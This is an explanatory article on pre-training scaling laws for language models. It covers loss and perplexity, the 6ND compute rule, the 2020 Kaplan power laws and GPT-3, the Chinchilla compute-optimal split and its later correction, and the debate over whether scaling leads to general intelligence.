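# Pre-training scaling laws for large language models as a route to general intelligence

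## Loss, compute and the argument from scaling

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers start with a network that has random settings, run it over a huge body of text and code, and adjust the settings so that the network gives a higher probability to the text that actually came next. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many such training runs, that predicts how well a model will do from its size, the amount of training text and the computing power used to train it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that prediction error falls along a smooth curve as all three grow.

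Many people have concluded from that curve that a big enough training run should produce a machine with general intelligence. They assume that the error will keep falling for as long as developers enlarge the run, and that a model that predicts text better is also more able in general. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), a paper critical of the idea, calls it the scaling hypothesis and says it underlies the dominant research programme of the past decade. The hypothesis remains influential. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed prediction error as a yardstick that all developers could share.

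### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens from a fixed list. Kaplan and colleagues used a list of 50,257 tokens, and OpenAI's later gpt-oss models use one of 201,088, according to OpenAI's *gpt oss*. Common words are usually single tokens, and rare words are split into several. In the 2020 study, 16.2 billion words of web text became 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word.

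Take the sentence "The soup was cold." and suppose that the tokenizer cuts it into five tokens, counting the full stop. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token on the list. Only the probability of the token that really comes next matters for the score. The surprise at that token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, in units called nats. With invented probabilities:

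| Text so far | True next token | Probability | Surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | soup | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| The soup | was | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| The soup was | cold | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The soup was cold | . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The surprises add up to 9.21 nats, so the average over the four predictions is 2.30 nats per token. This average is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Researchers measure it on text kept out of training so that a model cannot score well by memorising the text.

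Perplexity is the number *e* raised to the power of the loss, here *e*^2.30, or 10. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens. A model that had learned nothing and gave each of 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8. If further training doubled the probability of "cold" to 0.20 and changed nothing else, the loss on this sentence would drop to 2.13 and the perplexity to 8.4.

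No amount of training brings the loss to zero, because the preceding text often doesn't determine the next word. After "The soup was", a writer might continue with "hot", "good" or "cold". The part of the loss that comes from this uncertainty is called the irreducible loss.

Pachocki relies heavily on a second meaning of the same quantity. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that a token's surprise, measured with base-2 logarithms, is the smallest number of bits that can encode it for a reader who has the same model. The four predicted tokens in the soup sentence take about 13 bits in total. A better predictor is therefore a better compressor, and pre-training directly optimises a model's ability to compress its training text.

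Per-token loss depends on the tokenizer as well as on how well the model predicts text. Suppose another tokenizer cuts "soup" in two, and a second model using it gives the sentence the same overall probability. The 9.21 nats are now spread over five predictions, so the loss is 1.84 and the perplexity 6.3, though the second model predicts the text no better than the first one did. Davidmanheim (2026) raised this problem with Pachocki's proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, arguing that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would favor Anthropic's models. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the distortion. The problem does not arise within a family of models that share a tokenizer and a test text.

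### What a training run costs

A model's size, *N*, is the number of its parameters, which are the adjustable settings inside it. *D* is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Compute, *C*, is the number of arithmetic operations training takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), and it can be estimated simply from *N* and *D*.

Most of a model consists of large grids of parameters. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. This is the forward pass, and it yields a prediction. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to reduce the surprise. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth-observation data, sets out the count for a single layer. The computer has to find how the loss depends on the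 layer's inputs, so as to hand that information down to the layer below, and how it depends on the layer's own parameters. Each of these takes as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Two, two and two make six operations per parameter per token, and over the whole run

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. A machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second would take about ten years to do that many.

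The 6*ND* rule leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones, and that compute grows with the length of the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, put attention at typically less than 10% of total compute for the models of the time. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, *N* has to mean the active parameters. The rule is still accurate to within a few tens of per cent, which is good enough for most arguments about scaling.

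Running a finished model needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2*N* operations per token, or 350 billion for GPT-3. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also starts from the 2*N* figure. Training a model therefore takes about as much compute as having it process three times its training text, which for GPT-3 is 900 billion tokens.

### Power laws

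In a power law one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. For loss and compute the simplest form is

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^α,

where *C*₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to data. Multiplying the compute by some factor always multiplies the loss by the same smaller factor, wherever on the curve one starts. With α = 0.05, close to the value that Kaplan and colleagues found, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89. A loss of 3.00 goes to 2.67, then with another factor of ten to 2.38, then to 2.12.

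On ordinary axes, such a curve falls steeply and then seems to flatten. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log *L* = α log *C*₀ − α log *C*, a straight line with slope −α, so nearly every chart of a scaling law uses logarithmic axes, where equal steps multiply the value by the same factor. Weng (2026) notes in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that loss follows such a line against model size and dataset size as well as compute. Irreducible loss adds a constant to the formula, so the line must bend as it nears that floor. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the range they tested but said that one had to come.

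Because the line is straight, developers can train small models, extend the line and know roughly what a run a hundred times larger will achieve. But large improvements take enormous amounts of compute. At α = 0.05, halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* emphasizes this and argues that better algorithms have not changed it, since they lower the constant in front without changing the shape of the curve. That is right about the shape, but a lower constant can still save developers a lot of money on a run, and several such gains multiply together. Forecasters therefore often count effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain in training efficiency since some reference year. If new methods need 10^25 FLOP to reach a loss that took 10^26 in the reference year, the new run counts as 10^26 FLOP of effective compute.

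### The stages of training

Everything so far concerns pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token. This produces a base model, which continues any text it is given but does not necessarily answer questions or carry out tasks. In post-training, developers train the base model further, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. Inference is the use of the finished model, and developers can spend more compute there too, for example by letting the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

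In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, usually many times. A program or a person scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For recent language models, a computer can check most of the tasks automatically, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing code that has to pass tests.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says that pre-training gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Many practitioners would accept this division, but how literally to take it is one of the main points in dispute.

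### What counts as general intelligence

General intelligence here means the ability to do most of the intellectual work that people can do, including tasks the system wasn't specifically trained for. OpenAI's charter has a similar definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but it also requires autonomy. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects the charter's definition and rival definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) going back to 1997. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly wrote one of these into a contract. Under it, AGI arrives when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits, which nobody could forecast from a curve of prediction error.

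Forecasts of general intelligence vary widely with the definition used. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe eight families of definition, from matching a typical worker in most professions to automating AI research itself. They also report a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

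Some researchers have tried to define general intelligence with a score. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and adapts psychological tests in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory storage a glaring weakness. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that no comparison with "human level" can define AGI, because people differ so much and there is no agreed list of tasks or way to weight them. That objection seems correct as a point about formal rigour, but a rough definition is enough for the argument from scaling, provided that its proponents don't switch to an easier one partway through.

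### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the inference from the curve to general intelligence runs like this:

1. More compute, spent on larger models and more text, lowers the loss by a predictable amount.
2. Lower loss brings broader ability.
3. Compute, data and training efficiency can keep growing.
4. So scaling up pre-training leads to general intelligence.

Scaling laws themselves support only step 1, which is a claim about measurements. The shape of the curve is not evidence for or against step 3, which concerns chips, electricity, money and the supply of text.

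The argument depends mostly on step 2, and the case for that step is that good prediction requires broad skills. A model has to be able to multiply to put a high probability on the correct token after "17 × 24 =", and a large enough body of text contains passages that require almost every intellectual skill people have. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) describes, but rejects, the strong form of this view: the structure of general intelligence is latent in the regularities of a large and varied dataset, and a sufficiently large model will extract it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a different argument for the same conclusion. If learning is a search through possible models of the world, and planning is a search through possible futures, then more compute allows more search and so more intelligence, as it does in chess engines. The paper also notes that brute search fails badly on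 some classes of problem, and leaves open whether scaling is enough.

One difficulty with the argument from scaling is that a model can gain a real skill with almost no change in its loss, because loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to a hard sum. If a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 nats to zero, its average loss falls by only 0.000005 nats. A fall in loss must come from better prediction of something, but we cannot tell from its size which abilities the model gained.

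*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* raises a different objection. It argues that scale turns narrow intelligence into "broader narrow intelligence". The model covers more of the tasks implicit in its training text but remains a fixed system. Whether this counts against scaling depends on how far the coverage extends. A system that could do most intellectual work, including jobs that were new to it, would meet the working definition regardless of how it gained that ability.

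The fourth step follows from the first three only if developers can reach the loss at which general intelligence appears. Nobody knows what that loss is. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once OpenAI's models reach a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 on the company's own test text, but he adds that he does not know what those capabilities will be.

### The rival claim

An opposing view holds that the next gains will come mainly from scaling reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning at inference that it makes useful. This view took hold in late 2024, when no laboratory had produced a convincing leap over GPT-4 by size alone. Willison (2024), discussing an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, relayed the story that had become dominant, in which model scaling was dead and inference scaling would replace it. Jack Clark of Anthropic disagreed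 in a passage that Willison (2024) posted a few days later. Clark conceded that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had, but argued that scaling was continuing, with compute now going into running models as well as training them.

OpenAI's own figures have since given both camps some support. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in loss, and concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. But in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that since early 2026 the loss has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025.

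The two positions overlap, since reinforcement learning always starts from some base model, but they disagree about how much the base model matters. Pachocki holds that other methods are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that pre-training has already created. If so, a better base model raises the limit on what all those methods can achieve. The rival view is that reinforcement learning can greatly improve the abilities of a nearly unchanged base model, and its best evidence is the progress made between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

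## The power laws measured in 2020

Most of the early evidence for step 1 of the argument, that more compute lowers the loss by a predictable amount, came from OpenAI in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published their study on 23 January. By the end of October, OpenAI researchers had tested the laws on a model more than a hundred times larger and looked for similar laws in images, video and mathematics.

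### Earlier measurements

Theorists had long predicted that a model's error would fall as a power of the number of training examples, usually with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. With an exponent of 0.5, four times the data halves the error. Hestness, Narang and colleagues tested this at the Chinese company Baidu in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), using machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained on subsets of each dataset, each about twice as large as the last, and searched at every size for the model that did best on held-out data. The runs took roughly fifty years of processor time.

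They found power laws in all four fields, but the exponents were far smaller than theory predicted. For models that predict the next word, the exponent was 0.066, so halving the loss would take nearly 40,000 times as much text. Changing the network's design or the training algorithm moved the whole curve up or down but left its slope almost unchanged. For example, a better training algorithm lowered the loss of character-predicting models by about 5% at every data size. Because the exponent was so small, getting the same improvement from more data would have taken about 1.7 times as much text.

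Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put model size and data into a single formula. In the notation used here, its main part is

*L* = *a* / *D*^α + *b* / *N*^β + *c*.

The term with *D* is the error due to limited data, the term with *N* is the error due to limited model size, and *c* is the irreducible error. On a standard image dataset and a standard text dataset, the full formula matched the measured errors to within about 2%. When the researchers fitted it only to runs with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, it predicted the larger runs to within about 5%. But their biggest language model had only 41 million parameters, so nobody knew whether such formulas would hold for models of the size developers were starting to build.

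### What OpenAI trained

Kaplan and colleagues worked mainly with transformers, the type of network used in almost all large language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of similar layers that use attention. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embedding parameters, which form a table that turns each token into a list of numbers before the first layer. Nearly all the models fell on one curve when this table was left out of the count, whereas shallow and deep models seemed to follow different curves when it was included.

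The training text, WebText2, consisted of 20.3 million web pages linked from posts on the discussion site Reddit with a score of at least three. The researchers kept back 660 million tokens for testing. They also measured the loss on books, Wikipedia and a general sample of the web, none of which they had used for training.

The researchers varied the number of parameters, the amount of text (from 22 million to 23 billion tokens), the depth and width of the network, the length of the passages and the batch size, which is the number of tokens a model processes between adjustments of its parameters. They kept most other things the same. A standard run used passages of 1,024 tokens and batches of about half a million tokens. It made 250,000 adjustments and processed 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the whole dataset. The adjustments followed one schedule, growing in size for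 the first 3,000 steps and then shrinking gradually to zero.

### Three laws

The study's main result is a separate power law for each of model size, data and compute. Each law holds only when the other two quantities are large enough not to limit the model's performance.

| What limits the loss | Law | Change in loss when it doubles | Change in loss when it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size *N*, in parameters | *L* = (8.8 × 10^13 / *N*)^0.076 | −5% | −16% |
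| Data *D*, in tokens | *L* = (5.4 × 10^13 / *D*)^0.095 | −6% | −20% |
| Compute *C*, in petaflop/s-days | *L* = (3.1 × 10^8 / *C*)^0.050 | −3% | −11% |

A petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Each of the large constants is the point at which its formula would give a loss of exactly 1 nat. The constants depend on the tokenizer, so they have no deeper meaning.

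The compute law gives a loss of 2.66 nats for one petaflop/s-day of training compute. Halving that loss would take just over a million petaflop/s-days, almost 300 times what OpenAI later used to train GPT-3. The researchers didn't expect the law to hold at that scale.

The fits cover about eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in model size, but only a little over two in data. A power law matched the results much better than alternatives such as a logarithm. The compute law had to be corrected for batch size, because small batches use compute more efficiently, large batches finish sooner, and the best compromise shifts as the loss falls. The raw runs, all at one batch size, gave an exponent of 0.057. The researchers then estimated how little compute each run could have used with small batches, which gave the exponent of 0.050 that they recommended for predictions.

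The laws also held on text unlike the training data, which came from web pages popular on Reddit. On books, Wikipedia and the other test texts, the loss was somewhat higher but fell almost in parallel as the models grew. A model's loss on these other kinds of text depended almost entirely on its loss on text like its training data, regardless of its depth or how long it had trained.

### Size, data and shape together

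Developers usually have limited amounts of both parameters and text, so Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a joint law:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = [(*N*₀ / *N*)^0.74 + *D*₀ / *D*]^0.103,

where *N*₀ is 6.4 × 10^13 and *D*₀ is 1.8 × 10^13. With unlimited data the *D* term vanishes and the formula reduces to a law for size alone, with the same exponent of 0.076. With an unlimited model it reduces to a law for data. The constants differ slightly from those in the table because the researchers fitted them all at once.

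The formula predicts that enlarging a model from 100 million to a billion parameters lowers the loss from 2.76 to 2.32 if the training text is unlimited. With 220 million tokens, about a hundredth of WebText2, the loss falls only from 3.28 to 3.22. The model has begun to overfit, learning accidental details of its training text that don't help with new text. The researchers calculated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid this.

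Hestness and colleagues had found nearly the reverse. The best model size grew more slowly than the data, so roughly twenty times as much text called for a model eight times larger. The two teams used different networks and asked somewhat different questions. Hestness's team at Baidu looked for the best model for a given dataset, without the usual safeguards against overfitting, while OpenAI's team kept such safeguards and asked how much data a given model needs. Even so, the disagreement was an early sign that the relationship between model size and data was less settled than the relationship between either one and the loss.

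The OpenAI formula also has no equivalent of *c*, the floor in the formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues. The OpenAI researchers knew that real text must have a floor, but they could not estimate it because their results showed no bend.

For a fixed number of parameters, the shape of the network made little difference to the loss. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. Developers still have good reason to get the shape right, because when loss falls as compute to the power 0.05, a 3% improvement takes about 1.8 times the compute. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, an older design, matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where a model has more earlier text to draw on.

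It was unclear why loss should follow power laws, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* called the laws for size and compute "especially mysterious". It did suggest that depth would matter little if a deep transformer worked like a collection of shallower ones. Liu, at MIT, has since developed a similar idea in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*. On this account, a model has to represent many more features of text than its layers have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. Widening the network reduces the interference, and adding layers reduces error mainly by averaging.

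### Why larger models learn more from each token

Larger models reached any given loss after seeing fewer tokens. Between the smallest model and a very large one, the difference was a factor of almost 100. The formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to the course of training shows how this comes about:

*L*(*N*, *S*) = (6.5 × 10^13 / *N*)^0.077 + (2,100 / *S*)^0.76.

*S* is the number of adjustments, assuming large batches and unlimited text. The size term is the loss a model would approach if it trained forever, which is 2.80 nats for a model with 100 million parameters and 2.35 for one with a billion. The training term is the remaining gap above that loss, and it shrinks at the same rate for every model.

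| Target loss | Adjustments, 100 million parameters | Adjustments, 1 billion parameters | Model that needs less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 17,800 | 3,700 | The smaller, by a factor of 2.1 |
| 2.85 | 117,000 | 5,200 | The larger, by a factor of 2.2 |

At a target loss of 2.85, the smaller model is close to the lowest loss it can reach and is improving very slowly, while the larger model's loss is still falling fast. The best batch size for a given target is the same for both models, so the larger model's fewer training steps mean proportionally fewer tokens. Each token takes ten times as much compute to process in the larger model. The savings in tokens outweigh this extra compute at a target of 2.85, but not at 3.00.

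Each amount of compute therefore has a best model size, which grows with compute. The researchers estimated it in two ways. First, they found the model with the lowest loss for each amount of compute, and the best size grew as *C*^0.73. Second, they rewrote *S* in the formula in terms of compute, model size and batch size, then solved for the *N* that gave the lowest loss, which produced an exponent of 0.71. The two results aren't fully independent, since the formula was fitted to the same runs, but their agreement shows that the account is consistent.

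With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. Training should stop while the loss is still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach, whereas developers usually continued until it was within about 2%. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* estimated that stopping early with a model 2.7 times larger would reach the same loss with 65% less compute, and concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". This was the best advice available in 2020, but later experiments moved the best split a long way towards data.

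### Where the laws contradict each other

If developers followed that advice for long enough, the laws could not all stay true. The data law gives the lowest loss that a model of any size can reach with a given amount of text. Under the compute law, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11%, but the training text grows so slowly that this limit falls by only about 7%. The loss predicted by the compute law starts above the limit and falls faster, so it must eventually drop below it.

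Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of about 1.7 nats per token. They warned that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and the rounded constants in their paper give a crossing closer to 100,000 petaflop/s-days and 1.5 nats. The two lines are nearly parallel, so a slight change in either slope moves the crossing a long way.

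At least one of the laws had to fail by the point where they crossed. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also conjectured that models at the crossing would have extracted all the reliable information in natural language, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the irreducible loss. The data did not require this, because the crossing of two fitted curves might only show that one of them was inaccurate outside the range of the experiments. Comparing 1.7 nats with the 0.68 to 0.70 nats that Pachocki discusses would not test the conjecture, because OpenAI measures those on a different text.

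Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found the same contradiction in models of small images and proposed a less dramatic explanation. A model that sees its training data only once doesn't learn everything it could from it. Larger models learn more from the same data, so for a while the loss falls faster than the growth in data alone would allow. Once models learn nearly all they can from the data, the loss can fall only as fast as the growth in data allows. If so, they wrote, the best balance between model size and data might eventually change too.

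### GPT-3 as the first large test

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train, around a third of the compute at the predicted crossing. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as any model in the January study. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* cites that study as the reason for training such large models on comparatively little text. By the 2020 formula, the model should have been even larger, with nearly 500 billion parameters.

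OpenAI trained eight models on 300 billion tokens each. The smallest had 125 million parameters. About 60% of the training mixture came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which OpenAI had filtered from 45 terabytes of text to 570 gigabytes. The rest was WebText2, books and Wikipedia. OpenAI made more passes through the sources it considered better, with more than three through Wikipedia and less than one through Common Crawl.

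The loss stayed very close to the trend over two more orders of magnitude of compute. Henighan and colleagues give the exponent for the GPT-3 models as 0.048, against 0.050 in January. For GPT-3's compute, the January law gives a loss of 1.76 nats and the new fit gives 1.73. The comparison is slightly inexact because the test text was a little different and the passages were twice as long, but they estimated that these changes affected the loss by less than about 2%. This was strong evidence for step 1, because a curve fitted to small models held for one that cost far more to train.

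GPT-3 also gave the first substantial evidence on step 2, that lower loss brings broader ability. Instead of training the model further for each task, the researchers gave it a description of the task, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples, and had it continue the text. This is called few-shot learning, and it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Across 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose with model size, and it rose faster when the model was given examples.

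Without worked examples, GPT-3 scored 76% on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. The previous best was 68%. Other researchers had noted that a recent doubling of model size gained only 1.5 points on this test, and had argued that further increases in hardware and data were not the way forward. With worked examples, GPT-3's score rose to 86% while the smallest model's fell by almost 20 points, so the ability to use examples seems to have come with scale.

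Arithmetic improved most abruptly. Given examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved only half of the two-digit problems and less than a tenth of the problems in nearly every harder category. The law for model size predicts a difference in loss of only about 18% between the two models. Kaplan and colleagues had warned in January that smooth progress in the loss might hide changes of this kind.

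GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. The researchers searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, and its mistakes often looked like a failure to carry a one. It is less clear whether the model learned new tasks from the examples or recognised tasks from its training. The researchers thought both happened. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during pre-training, but it probably learned from the examples how to strip random symbols out of a word. It did this correctly two times in three.

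Progress was uneven, though. GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another, and no model of any size could reverse the letters of a word. The second failure may be partly due to tokenization, since a model that reads whole words or large pieces of them doesn't receive the letters separately. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, expected pure prediction to reach its limits. It noted that pre-training gives every token equal weight, whether or not the token matters, and that useful systems may need to pursue goals as well as predict. It suggested reinforcement learning as one of several possible additions.

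### Images, video and mathematics

It was still unclear whether these laws were specific to language. Henighan and colleagues trained transformers on about 100 million web images, 100 hours of video, images paired with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. In each case, a power law plus a constant for the irreducible loss fitted the results. The loss above that constant fell faster with compute than for text, with exponents between 0.10 and 0.19. The best model size grew with compute as roughly *C*^0.7 in every domain, which surprised the researchers and made the advice to favour model size look more general than it later proved to be.

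The irreducible loss was much easier to estimate for images than for text. For images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, it was about 600 nats per image, and models with around a billion parameters came within a few nats of it. For language, even the GPT-3 results were not enough for a meaningful estimate.

The researchers also took models trained to predict slightly larger images and trained them further to name the object in a picture. Larger models were better at this, following a smooth power law, even where their prediction loss had almost reached its floor. The last small reductions in loss evidently reflected much of what the models needed to recognise objects. This supports step 2, although the models had extra training on the task and the result concerns only one ability.

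The mathematics experiments included problems harder than any in the training data. Larger models did better on these problems, but only because they had reached a lower training loss. Models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well.

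## How to divide compute between model size and data

In early 2022 developers were still following the advice to use extra compute mainly for larger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but each had trained on only about 300 billion tokens. That March, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), also from DeepMind, concluded that all these models were much too large for the compute used to train them. It found that developers should enlarge a model and its training text at the same rate, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. People usually call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model the team built to test it.

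### Three ways to find the best split

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" reports results from more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. It uses three methods to estimate the best way to divide a given amount of compute between model size and data.

For the first method, they trained models of several sizes, four times each, with the longest run for each size 16 times as long as the shortest. Each run gives a curve of loss against compute. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they picked the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and the number of tokens it had processed.

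For the second, they fixed the compute at one of nine levels, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and varied the model size, so larger models were trained on less text. At each level, the plot of final loss against model size is shaped like a valley, because the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest have seen too little text. The researchers fitted a parabola to each valley to find its lowest point, then tracked how that point moved as compute grew.

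For the third, they fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β.

This has the same form as the formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues, with a size term, a data term and the irreducible loss, now called *E*. The published values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The best split follows from the formula. Since compute is about 6*ND*, a model 1% larger has to make do with 1% less text. That change lowers the size term by α per cent and raises the data term by β per cent. At the best split the two effects cancel, which means that

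α × *A* / *N*^α = β × *B* / *D*^β.

To keep this balance as compute grows, model size must grow as *C*^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, size and data both grow as the square root of compute.

| Method | Growth of best model size | Growth of best amount of data | Tokens for a model with 67 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss on the training curves | *C*^0.50 | *C*^0.50 | 1.5 trillion |
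| Valleys at fixed compute | *C*^0.49 | *C*^0.51 | 1.7 trillion |
| Fitted formula | *C*^0.46 | *C*^0.54 | 4.1 trillion |

### Errors in the third method

The fitted formula called for far more text than the other two methods did. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that this came from mistakes in the fitting. The researchers, at the research group Epoch AI, did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a chart in the DeepMind paper. The position of each point gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. Fitting the formula to 240 of these points produced

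*L* = 1.82 + 482 / *N*^0.348 + 2,085 / *D*^0.366.

With the revised constants, the best model size grows with compute as *C*^0.51. The best ratio for a model of Chinchilla's size is about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 70 under the published constants.

Part of the error arose because Hoffmann's team rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The rest came from the fitting program, which averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them. The averages were so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. The same fault made the error bars far too narrow. Hoffmann's team put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated would take about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team confirmed the fault.

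The correction strengthened the main result, since all three methods now agree. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the rule holds under changes to the original analysis. But 20 tokens per parameter is only an approximate figure for a particular kind of training. Hoffmann and colleagues measured a slightly higher exponent for model size, 0.53, when they trained on code, and DeepSeek found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for cleaner text. Hoffmann and colleagues' results also showed a slight curve where the rule assumes a straight line, so the best models at very large compute budgets may be smaller than it predicts.

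### One budget under both rules

Suppose a developer has 10^21 FLOP for training. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the 2020 rule would give a model with 4.68 billion parameters, which leaves enough compute for 36 billion tokens, or about 8 per parameter. Under the new rule, *D* is 20*N*, so *C* is 120*N*² and the best *N* is the square root of *C*/120. This gives a model with 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 58 billion tokens. The researchers trained a model close to each of these sizes, and the smaller one had the lower final loss.

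The rules diverge further as compute budgets grow. When compute increases a hundredfold, the model grows 29-fold and its training text 3.5-fold under the 2020 rule, while both grow tenfold under the new rule. By the new rule, OpenAI should have used GPT-3's compute to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. A model of GPT-3's size would have needed 3.7 trillion tokens and 12 times the compute, and a trillion-parameter model would need about 21 trillion tokens. The amount of text developers can get therefore became a central question for scaling.

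### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind tested the rule on a large scale by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of Gopher, with the same amount of compute, about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher trained on 300 billion tokens.

Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of test documents. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another test collection, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. It also needs about a quarter as much compute to run.

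The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.00 nats for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of little more than 1%. If those figures are about right, a tiny fall in total loss went with a large gain on exams. After subtracting the irreducible loss, which no model can remove, the fall is 14%.

The comparison did not fully isolate the effects of model size and data. Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm and a slightly different tokenizer, and with more than four times as much training text, it was more likely to have seen some of the test material. The two runs at this scale show clearly that Gopher was too large, but they are too few to tell whether the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter or, say, 15 or 30.

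### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind attribute much of the difference between their results and those of Kaplan's team to the training schedule. Developers usually shrink the adjustments to a model's parameters towards the end of a run, which lowers the final loss. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for its standard runs. Partway through such a run, the loss is higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached, so training on less text looked worse than it was. Hoffmann's team matched the schedule to the length of each run, and found that a schedule more than 25% too long clearly hurt the result. It also used larger models than Kaplan's team, many of whose 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters.

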